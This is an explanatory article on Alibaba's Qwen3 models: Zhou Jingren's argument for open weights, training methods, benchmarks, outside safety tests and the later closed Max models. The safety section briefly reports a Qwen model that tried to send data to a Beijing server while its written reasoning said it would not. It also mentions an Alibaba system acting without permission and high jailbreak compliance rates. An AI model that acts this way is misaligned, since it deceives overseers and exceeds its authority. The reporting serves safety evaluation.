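# Zhou Jingren and Alibaba's Qwen3 models: open weights, closed flagships and adoption

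## Zhou Jingren's case for releasing model weights

Zhou Jingren is a computer scientist and an executive at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group. In 2025 he was chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, which rents out computing power, and head of Tongyi Lab, which builds the company's Qwen language models. According to LatePost, a Chinese business publication, he joined from Microsoft in 2015, then worked in Alibaba's research institutes and ran search and recommendation for its shopping site Taobao. LatePost interviewed him for three hours before the release of Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 and called him the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3* is an English translation of that interview, in which Zhou explains why a company should give away models that are expensive to train.

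### What Alibaba gives away

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on a large amount of text. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get an answer. They usually charge per token. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without telling the developer.

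Alibaba releases the open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell what they download, provided they keep the legal notices and mark any files they change. A derivative model is one made by training a downloaded model further, for instance on legal documents.

Alibaba and Zhou call these releases "open source", a stronger claim than "open weight". Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can read and rebuild the program. Nobody can rebuild Qwen from its weights, because that would take the training data and the full training code. Alibaba has not published the data and discloses few basic facts about it. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI developers disclose, gives Alibaba zero for telling users that their data is used in training. The privacy policy for one product,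 Qwen Chat, mentions this use, but Alibaba does not disclose which other products contribute data.

### The argument from production

Zhou sees models as the next layer of what cloud companies sell. These companies began by renting out raw computing and storage, and later added data platforms and machine-learning tools. He calls models a core element of production, something businesses in general will need, whatever they make. He argues that openness helps models spread because firms will readily try a free model in their own operations.

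Some of Alibaba's customers support this view. Several of them joined Zhou on a Chinese television panel in January 2026, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*. Wang Qian, whose company builds models for robots, said he needed to merge Qwen's language and vision abilities into his own system, which a closed model did not allow. Qian Dongqi of Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners, valued being able to modify the model and sometimes run it locally. The guests were chosen for a programme about the success of Chinese models, and none of them argued that a cheap API would have worked just as well. Wang's reason still seems a good one, because it concerns what a customer can technically do with a model, whatever the price.

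Zhou also argues that openness makes the models better, which would give Alibaba a reason to pay for spreading them through the economy. More talented people around the world can work on them, he says, and firms that try them report back what works. The comparison with ordinary open-source software is weaker here. A programmer who fixes a fault in Spark, a system for processing very large data sets, can send the fix to the project, and everyone gets it in the next version. But when a firm improves its own copy of Qwen by retraining it on company documents, Alibaba has no easy way to merge the changed weights into the next generation. Alibaba benefits less directly, through published techniques, supporting software and knowledge of what people want.

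Zhou told LatePost that Alibaba chooses its model sizes to fit developers' needs, with 4 billion parameters suited to phones, 8 billion to PCs and cars, and 32 billion to large company deployments. But rivals can use open weights too. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used Qwen to make some of the smaller versions of its R1 model, and R1 drew attention away from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max at the start of 2025.

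### Android, Spark and the cost of training

LatePost asked what would happen if open release went badly and Alibaba lost the chance to sell closed models, and what worries senior managers had raised. Zhou said there had been no heated discussions. He thought staying closed was the greater risk, because open technology will at least catch up with closed technology and often develops faster. His examples were Spark and Android, Google's operating system for phones. He did not spell out the rest of the argument, but presumably, if a free equivalent is coming anyway, a company that held back will have no community of developers and a product it can no longer charge much for.

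Two successes do not establish a general rule. Linux, for example, never caught up with Windows on the desktop. Cost is a larger problem. Spark began as a university project, and a contributor needs little more than a computer and spare time, but a leading language model needs an enormous training run, and each new generation needs another. Zhou himself said on the January 2026 panel that only a small number of companies can afford computing on that scale. Open models will therefore keep up only as long as some of those companies keep paying for them and giving them away, which they can stop doing. The host of the same panel had just pointed out that Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, had moved back towards closed models.

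Android is the better comparison, since one rich company paid for it and earns its money from services around it. But Android users are harder to lose, because apps written for Android do not simply run on an iPhone. Developers can switch between models much more easily. When LatePost asked about reports that more than 20% of Qwen's developers had switched to DeepSeek after R1 appeared, Zhou replied that Alibaba had not observed significant migration, and that developers naturally try different models because an open community cannot be exclusive. He is probably right, but this also means that developers who come to Qwen for one release can leave when a competitor releases its next model.

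### Free models, paid computing

The argument looks much stronger alongside Alibaba's cloud business. Customers who adopt a free model still need computers to run it on, and Alibaba rents out computers. Zhou told LatePost that cloud and models have equal priority because neither does well without the other. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, was blunter at a conference in Dubai, where he said that Qwen is open and that the company makes its money when people train and run models on its infrastructure (Alibaba Group, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026). Li's *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙”* (2025), based on an interview with Zhou at Alibaba Cloud's annual conference, adds that many firms install open Qwen models on Alibaba Cloud themselves, and that counts of API calls don't include this use.

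Qian Dongqi said Ecovacs had spent about 1 million yuan on model calls in three months and might spend 10 million in 2026, though he did not say how much of it went to Alibaba. Alibaba's own evidence is that its cloud revenue grew 34% in the September quarter of 2025 and that its AI-related revenue had grown at triple-digit rates for nine quarters in a row. Neither figure shows how many customers came because Qwen was free.

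Customers can also use Qwen without paying Alibaba for computing, because the weights run on Amazon's machines or on their own. Alibaba Cloud, for its part, has offered DeepSeek's models from the beginning because, as Zhou explained, a cloud company should run many models well and let customers choose. Since Alibaba can earn money from computing for other people's free models, it needs a reason to pay to train its own. Zhou's answer is that a company with both a cloud and its own models can tune each to the other, improving performance and lowering costs. That is a plausible reason to own a model, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba should give one away. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judge the long-term viability of such business strategies uncertain. They also find that government support contributed substantially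 to the models' success and is not guaranteed to continue.

### Harry Shum's remark

LatePost asked Zhou about a less flattering explanation from Harry Shum, a former colleague of Zhou's at Microsoft, that whoever is in first place stays closed and whoever is second opens up. Zhou replied that open source had many successes, including the data-processing systems Spark and Flink, and then gave his reasons about production and innovation.

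This does not really answer Shum's point, which is about which companies choose to open their models and could be true even if every open project flourished. His remark also implies that a company that opened its models because it was behind will start to withhold its best work as it catches up. Zhou's argument implies the opposite, since a risk in staying closed should matter to leaders too. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3-Max closed five months later is the obvious test of the two arguments.

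By January 2026 Zhou had added an argument about the concentration of power. He said on the television panel that because so few companies can afford the computing, the most advanced technology could end up in the hands of a few giants, and that something as important as AI should not belong to them alone. He also argued that open models would help China shape technical standards, where it had previously followed them. The concern about concentration is serious, but releasing weights addresses only part of it. Released weights let many more people use and adapt a model but don't give them the means to train the next one, so everybody still depends on a handful of companies, including whichever ones are releasing weights at the time.

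### What he has said about safety

In the LatePost interview, "risk" means losing a market or backing the wrong technology. Neither the interviewer nor Zhou brought up misuse. "Security" comes up once, alongside stability, as something business customers expect of a cloud service.

His later appearances are similar. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) quotes him that July on spreading AI through industry and reports that he wants to help the open-source community grow. In September he told Li that the next hard problem was getting models to learn and evolve by themselves, and that the main challenges were managing memory, combining text with images and sound, and limiting energy use. He spoke of this as an engineering problem, though many safety researchers regard a model that improves itself as one of the most dangerous things a company could build. On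 the January 2026 panel he said he felt a deep sense of responsibility, then said Alibaba Cloud should supply the "water, electricity, and fuel" of the AI era. The speakers who raised security there were his customers, and they meant control over their own systems.

These four appearances span nine months, and an executive in his position makes many more, so they cannot show that he has never discussed misuse. But they are consistent with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The index notes that Alibaba Cloud's leaders rarely engage in public with extreme risks from AI. The company does take part in governance on narrower matters, and it helped draft China's binding national standard on labelling AI-generated content.

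The subject isn't taboo in China either. In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of papers from Tsinghua University, Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse advanced models and what governments could do about it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Misuse matters more for Zhou's policy than for a closed one because Alibaba cannot recall weights it has released. A company that hosts its model can ban an abusive customer, quickly add a filter, or switch the model off if someone discovers a dangerous ability. None of these measures stops people who run their own copies. They can also train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests, which takes far less computing than the original training.

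How much this matters depends on what the model can do, and models are becoming more capable. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) describes a meeting in London that April at which leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a joint warning. They wrote that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use within a year. The warning was about AI in general, but a model that gave such help would be hardest to deal with if copies were already on thousands of hard drives.

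Zhou does not reply to this in any of the four appearances, so the best replies come from elsewhere. One, a commentary in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place*, argues that tools that let everybody find software vulnerabilities will eventually favour defenders, because defenders can repair what they find. It concedes that the transition is dangerous and accepts proportionate measures to shorten it. This is a fair case for wide access to bug-finding tools, but it is much weaker when applied to biological weapons, because they exploit weaknesses that can't be patched like software.

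Defenders of open weights also argue that another release changes little if comparable weights are already in circulation. This argument works well for a company with mid-ranked models but badly for the one with the most capable open model, which Zhou says is Qwen.

The reply most in keeping with Zhou's reasoning is that the permanence of a release also protects users. No supplier or government can withdraw a model that a company holds on its own machines, and the company can keep its data in-house. This protection still depends on how the model behaves. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, found that a Qwen model tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test, although its written reasoning indicated that it would not. Cohere competes with Alibaba, and Alibaba was not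 immediately available for comment, so this is one side's account of one test. It is still a reason to restrict the network access of any model that acts on its own, wherever it runs. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a broader comparison of models acting as autonomous agents, in which open models did worst.

### How outsiders grade Alibaba Cloud

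The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Alibaba Cloud came sixth with a D-, or 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with a C+.

| Domain | Indicators | Alibaba Cloud | Best grade of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | F | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | C- | B- |
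| Safety frameworks | 4 | D- | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | D- | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | D | B+ |

The F for risk assessment is the grade most relevant to open release. This domain covers tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release, and trials of how much a model helps people do harm. A company that cannot recall its models needs to do this work before anyone downloads them. Alibaba Cloud also has no published safety framework stating which test results would make it add safeguards or hold a model back. One current-harms indicator covers whether a company protects its safeguards from removal by further training, to which any open-weight model is vulnerable.

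Qwen did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, and they thought Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They credited the company with properly handling an incident in which one of its systems had acted without permission. They also noted that both the Qwen team and a separate Alibaba security team work on safety.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba among four companies that did not answer the institute's survey for the index, so its grades rest on public material and may miss private work. Some of the criteria also reflect the institute's own outlook. Companies gain credit for answering the survey and for endorsing a statement, promoted by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. These limitations do not explain away Alibaba's F for risk assessment.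 The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, gave Alibaba Cloud a score of 0.98 and ranked it last of eight, so its higher rank in 2026 did not come from a better score.

A count of published safety test results supports the same conclusion. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released since 2021 by nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba. SemiAnalysis could find a published safety result for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available by launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the summary gives no separate figure for Alibaba. Timing matters for open-weight models because if a bad result comes out after launch, the developer can warn users but cannot recall the copies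 they have already downloaded.

On 18 November 2026, Alibaba committed to more safety research by agreeing to set up a joint centre with Huazhong University of Science and Technology, according to TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心*. The centre's first nine projects cover attacks on large models and defences against them, the security of agents and devices, software security, and privacy.

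## The open Qwen3 release of April 2025

Qwen3 is the best evidence for Zhou's policy, because Alibaba gave away the flagship along with the small models. Anyone could download all eight under the Apache 2.0 licence. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team built them and lists Zhou as a core contributor.

### Eight models and the memory they need

Six of the models are dense, meaning they use every parameter to process every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their names give the total and active parameter counts, so Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them at a time. The team trained the series on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. Earlier Qwen models had extracted some of this text from PDFs and written some of it themselves.

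Each layer of an MoE model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. In Qwen3-235B-A22B each layer has 128 experts. For every token the router picks 8 of them, or about 6%, and the layer combines their results. The share of all parameters that are active is higher, about 9%, because other parts of the model, such as those that relate each word to the words before it, process every token.

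This saves computing but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded. Models are commonly stored at two bytes per parameter, so every billion parameters take up 2 GB.

| Model | Active parameters | Memory for the weights | Use Zhou suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | all | 1.2 GB | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | all | 3.4 GB | |
| Qwen3-4B | all | 8 GB | phones |
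| Qwen3-8B | all | 16 GB | PCs and cars |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 28 GB | |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 64 GB | large company deployments |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 billion | 60 GB | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | 470 GB | |

Zhou suggested the 4B model for phones, many of which have only 8 GB of memory. It can fit if each parameter is stored less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the model needs only 2 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The 32B model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB, which may be why Zhou called it the size that companies like most. The flagship needs at least six such chips. It does less computing per token than the 32B model but takes up seven times the memory, so it makes most sense for a provider that serves many users from one copy. Few people can run it at home, and a customer who wants a private copy will probably rent the machines, which suits a cloud company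 like Alibaba.

### One model, two modes

Alibaba previously had separate models for reasoning and for ordinary conversation. Qwen3 combined them. In thinking mode, the model writes out step-by-step reasoning before its answer, and in non-thinking mode it answers directly. In the Pandaily interview, Zhou said having both modes let developers balance quality against cost. He also said such a model was far harder to train than a pure reasoning model, because it had to learn two patterns of output.

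After pretraining, the team trained its largest dense model, the 32B, and its largest MoE model, the 235B, in four more stages.

The team first fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model, generated the solutions. The team removed problems that an ordinary model could solve without reasoning, along with solutions that were rambling or showed signs of guessing. It kept this stage short to leave room for improvement in the next one.

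Alibaba then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with answers that a program could check. The model attempted each problem many times, and training made the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Over 170 training steps, the 235B model's score on AIME'24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, a gain of four or five questions out of 30.

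In the third stage the team taught the model to answer without reasoning. It fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with and without reasoning and added a flag, /think or /no_think, to the user's messages. In the /no_think examples, the space for reasoning was left empty. If a conversation contained several flags, the model had to follow the last one.

The final stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of everyday tasks, such as following instructions, using software tools and keeping to a format. When a rule could not check the answer, another model scored it. The 32B model's accuracy at switching modes on request rose from 88.7% to 98.9%.

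### The thinking budget

Reasoning can take thousands of tokens, which cost money. Qwen3 therefore lets the user set a thinking budget, a limit on the number of tokens it can use for reasoning before it answers.

Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. The model calculates that 333 are divisible by 3, 200 by 5 and 66 by both. It subtracts 66 from each of the first two counts, leaving 267 and 134, and is checking its method on a smaller case when it reaches the reasoning limit. The software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the model must answer from what it has. The model adds 267 and 134 and answers 401. If the limit had come before it counted the overlap, it might well have answered 533.

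The team found that Qwen3 could work from unfinished reasoning once it had learned both modes, without being trained to do so. Its scores in mathematics, science and coding rose smoothly as the reasoning budget grew.

### Teaching the small models from the large ones

The other six models skipped the four stages and learned from the two large ones through distillation. The small model, or student, first trains on answers that a large model, the teacher, has written in both modes. Then the student writes its own answers. At each step, both models give a probability to every possible next token, and training pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

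The team compared this with reinforcement learning, starting from the same partly trained 8B model and using only mathematics and coding problems.

| Training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Distillation from a teacher | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the computing. One likely reason is that the student gets feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning on problems like these gives it one score for a whole solution. The figures exclude the computing used to train the teacher, so the saving applies only to developers who already have a good large model.

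The second step needs the teacher's full probabilities, which hosted services rarely provide. Alibaba released the weights of both teachers, so outsiders could use the same method to make their own small models. This supports Zhou's policy, though he did not mention it in the interview.

### How good Qwen3 was in 2025

Newer models have long since overtaken Qwen3, but its scores matter for Zhou's claim that open models at least catch up with closed ones. The team published these results comparing the flagship with DeepSeek-R1, also an open model, and two closed models.

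| Test | Qwen3-235B, thinking | Qwen3-235B, not thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'25 (mathematics) | 81.5 | 24.7 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 70.7 | 35.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 70.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 71.1 | 62.9 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 89.5 |

Qwen3 beat DeepSeek-R1 on 17 of 23 tests with about a third of the parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model at the time, beat Qwen3 on 15. The best open model was therefore close behind the closed leaders and ahead of them in places, roughly as Zhou had claimed, though these are Alibaba's own tests. Reasoning more than tripled Qwen3's mathematics score but made almost no difference to how well it followed instructions, which is a good argument for letting users turn reasoning off.

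### Did merging the modes cost accuracy?

The team tested the 32B model after each of the last three stages. These are its scores in thinking mode.

| Test | After reasoning training | After merging the modes | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Tool use (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

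The model got slightly worse at hard problems, losing a total of 2.4 points on AIME'24, or less than one question in 30. But it became much better at following instructions and using tools, and the team chose to accept the trade-off.

It is less clear that merging the modes caused the loss. The third stage also introduced general material such as translation and role-play, and the team suspected that this breadth weakened the specialised skills. The team reported no comparison with a model trained on the same general tasks in thinking mode only, which would be needed to separate the two effects. The flagship shows no loss on this exam, scoring 85.1 at the end of its reasoning training and 85.7 in the final results.

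### The split of July 2025

Zhou had told LatePost in April that hybrid models would be an important trend, but Alibaba dropped the design within three months. According to Qwen's release notes, the team updated three of the eight sizes (4B, 30B and 235B) between 21 July and 6 August 2025 and released each as two separate models. The Instruct versions only answer directly, and the Thinking versions always reason first. The team named them "2507", after the year and month.

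VentureBeat quotes the team as saying on X that it had talked to users and wanted "the best quality possible" from each type of model. Qwen also mentions further research in its documentation. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of the April design, and the newsletter Interconnects concluded that training a hybrid was more trouble than it was worth.

The new versions scored better, but the team had also spent three more months improving them, so their scores don't show how much the split contributed. Users who wanted both modes of the flagship now had to store two models, and keeping both loaded took 940 GB of memory instead of 470 GB. A cloud provider with many customers can easily keep both models busy, but a small firm running its own copy can't, and open weights are supposed to help that kind of user. The five sizes without an update kept the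 hybrid design.

### What Alibaba published about safety

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* has dozens of tables of test results, none of them about safety. According to the report, the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data by educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the text. This may well have removed some dangerous material, but the team gave no details of what it took out.

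The report groups some tests under the heading "alignment", a word that safety researchers use for making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In the report, it covers following instructions, writing well and giving answers that users prefer, so a model could score highly and still help someone commit a crime.

The team reported no tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. It also reported no tests of misuse, not even how often the models refuse harmful requests. It may have run such tests privately, but people deciding whether to build on Qwen3 had no results from the team to consult.

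### What other tests found

Outside researchers have since filled part of the gap. The April models can switch reasoning on and off, so researchers can test the same weights on the same harmful questions in both modes.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four small Qwen3 models on two standard sets of harmful requests. Another AI model judged whether each final answer gave real help. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports a similar test of three larger models on 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes requests disguised to get past refusals. The Qwen team also tested its 4B model on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, reporting the results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), months after the release.

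| Source | Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| | 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| | 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| | 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| | 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| | 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 4B | 35.3% | 41.0% |

The levels depend heavily on the questions and the judge. With a different judge, the Qwen team's own figures rise to 52.5% and 56.2%. The difference has the same direction in every row, though for the 8B model in the test by Latif and colleagues it is small enough to be chance. When they also counted harmful help in the written reasoning, the increase was clear at all four sizes.

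Nobody has established why reasoning has this effect. One plausible explanation is that a model becomes less likely to refuse a task once it starts working out how to complete it. In a mild example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a user asked for a strategy to multiply their money tenfold on GameStop shares with borrowed funds, ignoring the risks. Qwen3-4B refused with thinking off, but with thinking on it reasoned about what the user wanted and started to help.

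*SafeRBench* (2025), by contrast, reports that thinking made the smallest model and the 235B flagship riskier but the middle sizes safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail. This benchmark grades how serious and how practical an answer is, which may explain part of the disagreement. It is still unclear whether thinking makes the middle sizes safer. Developers should test the model in whichever mode their customers will use.

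Latif and colleagues also tested three large commercial models, which gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of the same kinds of request. The comparison is a little unfair to Qwen3, because its 4B and 8B models did about as well as other small open models. The results were more worrying when the researchers reworded the requests in 20 different styles. Under the most effective style, Qwen3 models complied more than 92% of the time in either mode.

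All these tests measure whether a model complies with a request, not whether its answer is any good. A 0.6B model that answers a question about explosives probably gets the chemistry wrong. The 235B model's answers might be accurate enough to be dangerous, but measuring that would require dangerous-capability tests, which Alibaba's report does not include.

### Filters and repairs

Later in 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, its main safety release for the series. It is a set of filter models in three sizes, also under Apache 2.0, that classify a user's request or a model's answer as safe, unsafe or controversial. The "controversial" label lets each operator decide how strict to be. One version checks complete texts, and another checks an answer token by token so that an operator can stop it partway through. The filters cover 119 languages and categories including violence, self-harm, copyright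 and politically sensitive topics.

The filter is useful for a company that wants to run Qwen3 responsibly. It does little against deliberate misuse, because it is a separate program and someone with bad intentions will not install it.

A more durable approach is to train the model itself to behave better. The Qwen team also tried this, using Qwen3Guard to score the 4B model's answers during reinforcement learning. When the team rewarded safety alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. When it also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share of safe answers in thinking mode rose from 59.0% to 97.4%, and the model refused no more often than before. Its abilities declined somewhat, with its science score falling from 55.9 to 51.2. *ThinkSafe* (2026), from outside Alibaba, reports similar gains. Extra safety training cut the average rate of harmful answers from 17.4% to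 3.0% for the 14B model and from 19.7% to 5.6% for the 32B, with almost no change in reasoning ability.

So the weaknesses of the April models were largely fixable, at least on tests of this kind, and Alibaba could have fixed many of them before the release. Further training can undo such repairs, on purpose or by accident. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety got worse even after harmless fine-tuning. A company that trains Qwen3 on its own documents therefore needs to test the result again, even if the original model did well.

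## Qwen3-Max and the mix of open and closed releases

Zhou introduced Qwen3-Max on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual technology event in Hangzhou. The model was much larger than the flagship Alibaba had released with open weights five months earlier, and Alibaba did not release its weights. Zhou had seven releases to present, and KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025) reports that he rushed his slides and still ran over time.

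Qwen3-Max is an MoE model with more than a trillion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, about as many as the April models were trained on. The other releases were Qwen3-Next, with a design that is cheaper to train; Qwen3-VL, which processes images and video; Qwen3-Omni, which also processes sound; an upgraded Qwen3-Coder for programming; Wan2.5-Preview, which generates video; and Fun, a family of speech models.

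Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max through its API. According to *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, the price in Singapore was $1.20 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens cost 2.4 cents. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni were free to download under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also sold hosted access to them, and a request of the same size to the largest Qwen3-VL model cost about half as much.

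At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-Max takes up more than 2,000 GB, so running it requires at least 25 data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. If Alibaba had released the weights, few customers could have run the model themselves, and rival cloud providers would have had the most to gain.

### Performance in September 2025

In Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, the Qwen team made claims about two versions of the model, and some press reports conflated them.

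Customers could use Qwen3-Max-Instruct straight away. A preview had ranked third, ahead of GPT-5-Chat, on Text Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The finished version scored 69.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the ability to repair real software. On Tau2-Bench, which tests tool use, it scored 74.8, beating Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was still in training, scored 100% on AIME'25 and on HMMT, another hard American school competition. It could write and run code, and it could work on several solutions in parallel and pick the best, as The Decoder explains. Zhou told Li that the scores came from advances in tool use and parallel reasoning. These methods are legitimate, but they use several times as much computing. The open flagship scored 81.5% on AIME'25 in April without such help, so the difference between the two scores is a poor measure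 of how much better the new model was.

Qwen3-Max did less well in outside tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, ranked it 13th of 139 when it came out. Epoch now gives Qwen3-Max 142 on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 138 for an open model Alibaba released in April 2025 and 143 for another from 25 July. The July model is probably the Thinking version of the 235B, which would have an advantage over a model that answers directly. Still, in September 2025 anyone could download an Alibaba model about as good as the one it charged for.

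### An open-source pledge and a closed flagship

The Qwen team called Qwen3-Max its largest and most capable model and offered it only through the chat app and the API. Epoch AI lists its weights as closed. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* later mistakenly called it Alibaba's largest and most powerful open-source model.

The mistake is understandable because, on the same day, chief executive Eddie Wu said Alibaba remained committed to open-sourcing Qwen and wanted to make it the operating system of the AI era (Alibaba, 2025). GMT8 Press' *Wu Yongming* (2025), which uses his Chinese name, reports that he said "We firmly choose open source" and expected open models to create far more value and reach far more places than closed ones.

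Wu did not promise to release every model, so he did not strictly break his word. His comparison with Android fits the mixed policy quite well, because Google publishes the core of Android and keeps its own apps and services closed. But if open models really create far more value, it is odd to keep the biggest one closed, and Wu is not reported to have explained why.

### How Alibaba explained the mix

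Zhou gave interviews the same day. He told Li that companies now compete on how fast they can improve the whole system of model, cloud and infrastructure, rather than on a single model. He said very few companies in the world could run the huge distributed systems needed for cheap and reliable model services. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba Cloud Chief Technology Officer Zhou Jingren* (2025) adds that he saw large models as in a middle stage, where progress is gradual and nobody gains by holding work back for one big release.

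This is a sensible account of the industry, but it doesn't explain why Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed. If anything, it favours releasing the weights. Keeping a model secret has little value if its successor will overtake it within months, and a rival that copied the weights would still lack the system around them. Li also points out that many firms run open Qwen models on Alibaba Cloud, which is another reason for release, though this is the reporter's own point and not a quotation from Zhou.

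Zhou does not explain in any of these accounts why some models are open and others closed. He may have done so elsewhere, but not in any well-known statement. Other people at Alibaba have come closer to explaining it.

In Dubai in February 2026, Joe Tsai said that Alibaba earns money from open Qwen models through its cloud, and that companies that only make models struggle to profit from giving them away. Alibaba Group published his remarks with a list of its recent models, including two closed ones, Qwen3-Max and its reasoning version. Tsai's argument explains how Alibaba can afford to open its models, but not why it keeps some closed.

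Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, was more direct. Hwang, relaying a South China Morning Post story for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, reports that Zheng wrote on X that building a flagship with the best possible performance always came first, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not especially important or urgent. This account is third-hand, and it concerns the order of work more than who gets the weights. But it suggests that at least one person on the team did not see open releases as the main job.

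Hwang also reports the only specific reason Alibaba Cloud has given for keeping a model closed. The company released Qwen3-Omni openly but kept its successor, Qwen3.5-Omni, closed, and said the Omni series was relatively unpopular with developers, judging by downloads on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models. That may explain why Alibaba saw little benefit in another open release, but not what harm one would have done.

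### Closed models before Qwen3-Max

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, from the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, traces Alibaba's closed Max line back to January 2025. An earlier issue, *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, dates the company's closed top models to late 2025, which is too late. The newsletter had itself noted in 2025 that Qwen3-Max was closed like Alibaba's other Max models. Qwen2.5-Plus and Qwen2.5-Turbo, two other hosted models, were probably closed as well.

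Alibaba has sold closed models alongside its open ones from the start. Its first chatbot model, Tongyi Qianwen, was closed, and Qwen began as an open side project, according to Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026). The closed Qwen3-Max stood out because the largest Qwen3 model before it was open.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
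| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | closed |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235B | open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | closed |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni | open |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5, up to 397B | open |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | closed |
| Spring 2026 | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | closed |
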